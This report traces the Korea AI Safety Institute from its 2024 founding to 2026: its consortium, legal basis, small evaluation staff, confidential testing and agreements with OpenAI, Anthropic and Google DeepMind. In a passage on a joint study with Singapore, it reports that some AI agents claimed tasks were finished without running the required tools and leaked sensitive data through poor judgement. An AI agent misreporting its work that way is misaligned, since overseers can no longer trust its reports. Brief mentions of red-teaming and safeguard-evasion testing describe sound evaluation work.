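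At the ceremony, 24 organisations signed a memorandum of understanding to form the Korea AI Safety Consortium, with the institute as its hub. The members included Naver, Kakao, KT, Seoul National University, Korea University and KAIST, a science and technology university. Asia Economy reported that they agreed to develop and test safety frameworks together, study how Korea should respond to international norms, and cooperate on technology. The institute needed these partners because it had eight ETRI staff, and some of the partners had more safety researchers than it did. Naver, for example, had opened a centre for AI ethics and safety that January.

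The American institute had a similar consortium with more than 200 members. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to let the institute evaluate their models before release and share its findings with them. The Korean memorandum, as reported, contained only a general promise of cooperation and did not commit any company to hand over an unreleased model.

Kim assured them that the institute would be a collaborative body, not a regulator. It would help Korean companies reduce the risks that held back their competitiveness, and would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. He said they should deal with regulation and certification from the research stage onwards to overcome foreign barriers. Maeil Business Newspaper gave the European Union's data protection law as an example of such a barrier. In *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview with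 The Asia Business Daily, he compared his role to a sherpa's, helping companies over the barriers to offering AI services worldwide.

The assurance was ordinary for a safety institute, and sensible, since the institute could not force companies to give it access to their models and needed their trust. But a body that exists partly to help companies sell their products may hesitate to report that a product is dangerous. Publishing test results is one way to guard against this. The British institute had published results in May, although without naming the models. Kim said in the same interview that the Korean institute would keep its evaluation results confidential, which would make companies more willing to cooperate but make it hard for outsiders to judge how rigorous the tests were.

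### How the institute describes its origin

The institute traces its origins to the summit. On its recruitment page, the institute says it will carry out its work "in line with the Seoul Declaration". The oldest items in its press archive are a video about the summit and the British government's announcement of the network, both from May 2024. In a slide in *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship* (Kim, 2025), the director placed Korea AISI and its foreign counterparts on a timeline of the summits, beginning with Bletchley.

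The phrase "in line with" is careful and accurate, since the Declaration did not require Korea to found an institute. The institute's pages on its vision, organisation and recruitment do not mention Ryu Je-myung's announcement in February or the AI-Semiconductor Initiative. The institute has an obvious reason to prefer the summit as a starting point, because it represents Korea abroad, where a declaration by ten countries and the European Union gives it more standing than a ministry official's remarks at a trade fair. Its account is therefore good evidence of the mandate it claims, but less reliable on where the idea came from.

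## The institute compared with the 2024 plan, 2025 and 2026

By its second anniversary in November 2026, Korea AISI had a legal basis and a place in the national AI plan, and it had tested dozens of models. But it had only six people to carry out technical tests, and its director was still seeking a way to examine new models before companies released them.

### Legal basis and the national plan

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute to protect people from the risks of AI and maintain public trust in it. The article lists tasks similar to those MSIT had planned: analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods, researching safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. It also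 allows the government to fund the institute.

The Act gives the institute a limited legal footing. A future minister could stop running the institute without breaking the Act, and it remains part of ETRI because the Act did not make it a separate legal body.

The institute also outlasted the presidency of Yoon, who had promised it. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, six days after the institute opened. The National Assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election in June. His government kept both the institute and its director, Kim Myuhng-joo.

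In February 2026 it also gave the institute new tasks. The National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT (2026), in *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, their action plan for 2026 to 2028, set out 99 tasks for the government, the last of which concerns AI safety. Korea AISI has three jobs to complete or advance by the end of 2026:

- helping MSIT prepare a programme for safety technology and for evaluating advanced AI throughout its life
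- starting a joint research initiative with the American, British and Japanese institutes, including staff exchanges
- leading the development of a safety framework that is compatible with other countries' rules

The committee and the ministry described this work as a natural extension of what Korea had already done, listing its attendance at Bletchley, the Statement of Intent and the founding of the institute. They did not mention Yoon. A government of the rival party had therefore adopted the institute as its own policy, which a president's pledge could not guarantee. But they set no staff or budget target for the institute, and they gave some related work to others. The National Intelligence Service is to build a red-teaming system for public-sector AI by mid-2027, together with private security companies and authorized hackers.

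### Staff, computers and money

The most detailed public figures on the institute's capacity come from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, reported that he obtained them from MSIT and the institute in September 2026. The evaluation office had seven people, one of whom worked on law and norms. The other six ran the tests, checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack, supply dangerous biological information or be tricked into ignoring its safeguards.

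| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | None given | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term | Over 80 billion |
| United Kingdom | About 200, including more than 100 technical staff | None given | About 121.6 billion |

Korea's figure of six includes only evaluators, so it is fairer to compare it with Britain's technical staff of more than 100 than with the British institute's total staff of 200. Some of those technical staff may do research rather than evaluations. The American and Japanese figures cover "related" staff, which may also be a broader category than the Korean one.

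Britain's institute had a budget nearly 14 times the size of Korea's. The American institute's budget was more than two and a half times Korea's, and Japan's was at least nine times Korea's. The Japanese government reached that amount through a supplementary budget, so it may not be a normal year's spending.

In October 2024 MSIT planned for a staff of about thirty. Lee's figures cover only one of the institute's three planned divisions, so they do not show whether it reached that size. If it did, evaluators make up only a fifth of the staff. Either way, the opening-day warnings about staffing have proved correct for evaluation, the institute's central task.

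The evaluators had five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, and the institute rented two of these servers from a private cloud company. Lee's office argued that this was too little to properly test models with trillions of parameters or models without safeguards. The need for computing power is also growing. In an interview on 19 November, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, published by the same journalist, 김 (2026), Kim explained that fixed questions reveal little about how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using programs and outside services, will act. To test an agent for cyberattack risk, evaluators have to watch it find a weakness, enter a simulated system and work towards a goal. Such tests take longer and need many repetitions, which raises the cost.

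### What the institute tested and published

The small team tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). In May 2026 the institute published a list of the models and what the tests covered, but no scores, and most of the results stayed private. The exception was Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute had evaluated with the Telecommunications Technology Association in what it presented as Korea's first AI safety evaluation.

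Kim had defended confidentiality in January 2025 as a way to win companies' cooperation. By mid-2026, the policy had led some observers to question what the institute had achieved. People in the industry suspected that the institute also withheld detailed results because they might have shown how far Korean models were behind foreign ones. Some of those Korean models came from MSIT's own project to develop independent foundation models, whose safety the institute also evaluated.

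On 15 June 2026 the institute published its first report with detailed figures and recommendations, which it wrote with Singapore's institute. Kim then said that the institute would publish as much of its future evaluations as possible unless the company refused, and that it might withhold some models' names. This is a clear improvement on the earlier practice, but a company with bad results can still keep them private.

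The institute has done more of what MSIT planned than might be expected for its size. Besides the 42 models, it has helped evaluate AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly started using them, according to Kim. He wants specialist companies to do some evaluations with the institute's support, because judging whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. He has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

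### The proposal to separate it from ETRI

Lee argued that an institute under ETRI would struggle to recruit specialists and to evaluate AI independently. He proposed amending the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its appointments. The amendment would undo the arrangement that let MSIT open the institute quickly in 2024.

His argument about recruitment is plausible, since ETRI controls hiring and pay. But the British, American and Japanese institutes also belong to larger public bodies, so legal independence doesn't explain why they are bigger. They have more money, and a separate Korean institute with 8.9 billion won would still be small. It would also have to pay for administration that ETRI now provides.

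The argument about impartial evaluation seems stronger, although ETRI is only part of the problem. MSIT funds the institute and also leads the project whose models the institute evaluates. Separating the institute from ETRI would not remove that conflict unless the law also protected the institute's budget and right to publish from interference by the ministry.

Kim told ZDNet Korea in September that Britain had the most advanced evaluation techniques and that Korea was strengthening its own to catch up. His published remarks did not address the proposal, and the article included no reply from MSIT. In the action plan, the government had already promised a new "national superintelligence institute" guaranteed independence, funding and any necessary legislation, but it made no such promise to Korea AISI. MSIT was to open the new institute by the end of 2026.

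Lee's proposal was well timed because the Act was already under revision. In September a South Korean government study group began drafting clauses from its ideas for changing the law, and it was also considering AI agents and robots. Members of the National Assembly had introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The bills it describes covered subjects such as security, training data, labels for AI-generated content and workers' rights, and none would have changed the institute's status. One would allow the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. If it passed, someone would have to test those models, and the six evaluators would be the obvious choice.

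### A node in a changed network

Yoon had promised that the institute would be a node in a global network, but the network's two leading members soon shifted towards security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious security threats, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on national security and foreign AI. In July 2026, for example, the American centre tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for cyber and biological risks and for weaknesses in its safeguards. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

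Technical cooperation continued after the changes. In July 2025, several members published reports on their second and third joint exercises, in which they had tested the same models and compared their findings. Korea's evaluators also work on cyber and biological risks, so their work still overlaps with that of the British and Americans.

But Korea's agenda is broader. In his November interview, Kim spoke at length about harm to ordinary people, including those who do not use AI themselves. An agent might delete someone's files or spend their money, and a student might use AI glasses to cheat in an exam, putting honest candidates at a disadvantage. The institute plans to open a website for reporting such harms, possibly in early 2027, and 80 volunteers began reporting AI faults to it in November 2026. This work is closer to the wide remit of 2024 than to the narrower British and American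 priorities.

Cooperation with Singapore has produced the clearest results. In the first half of 2026 the two institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved. They found that agents could look up, pass on or disclose such data through errors of judgement. Agents that were good at their tasks did not always handle data safely, and some reported a job as finished when they had not run the tools it required. The institutes described the failures but identified the models only as A, B and C, so readers could not tell which products to avoid.

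Work with Japan is at an earlier stage. The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). The Koreans presented their policy research, evaluations, and methods for attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. The Japanese described a project to build safety and security tests for generative AI in Japan. They also discussed how to evaluate models in different languages and cultures, which Korea had agreed in November 2024 to work on with Japan and Singapore.

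The institutes did not announce a joint project or a timetable. Their technical staff first met almost two years after that agreement, which is slow progress for neighbours with such similar needs. MSIT's ambition to host the Asia-Pacific hub also looks harder to achieve, since Japan plans to have 60 staff by the end of 2026.

### Access to models before release

Korea AISI still depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and in 2026 it built closer ties with leading developers. On 17 June it signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the company's fourth with a national institute after those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The partners agreed to share evaluation methods, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and good practice for high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for tests suited to the Korean language and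 society. They left specific projects and dates to later talks, according to *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* (김, 2026).

The agreement may also help the government apply the AI Basic Act. The law places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. No model was subject to those duties in June 2026. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, expected more models to approach the threshold and pointed out that officials need developers' cooperation to check how much computation a model used. OpenAI's help with this was hoped for but was not among the reported terms of the agreement.

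MSIT reached its own agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic on 18 June. The Google DeepMind agreement is the basis for talks on safety frameworks and testing methods. Under the Anthropic agreement, the two sides plan to red-team autonomous agents, assess the risk of misuse in Korea and share information about cyber threats. These plans are more concrete than the general promise of cooperation that Korean companies signed in 2024. As reported, none of the three agreements gives the institute the right to examine a model before its release, a right the American institute gained in its 2024 agreements.

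Kim confirmed in November 2026 that the institute still had to secure this access. He said companies do not grant access just because evaluators want it, so Korea would need better testing skills as well as diplomacy and new rules. He also repeated that the institute supplies evidence for companies and the government to act on, but does not license or stop releases. Its evidence is therefore useful only if it reaches them before they decide.
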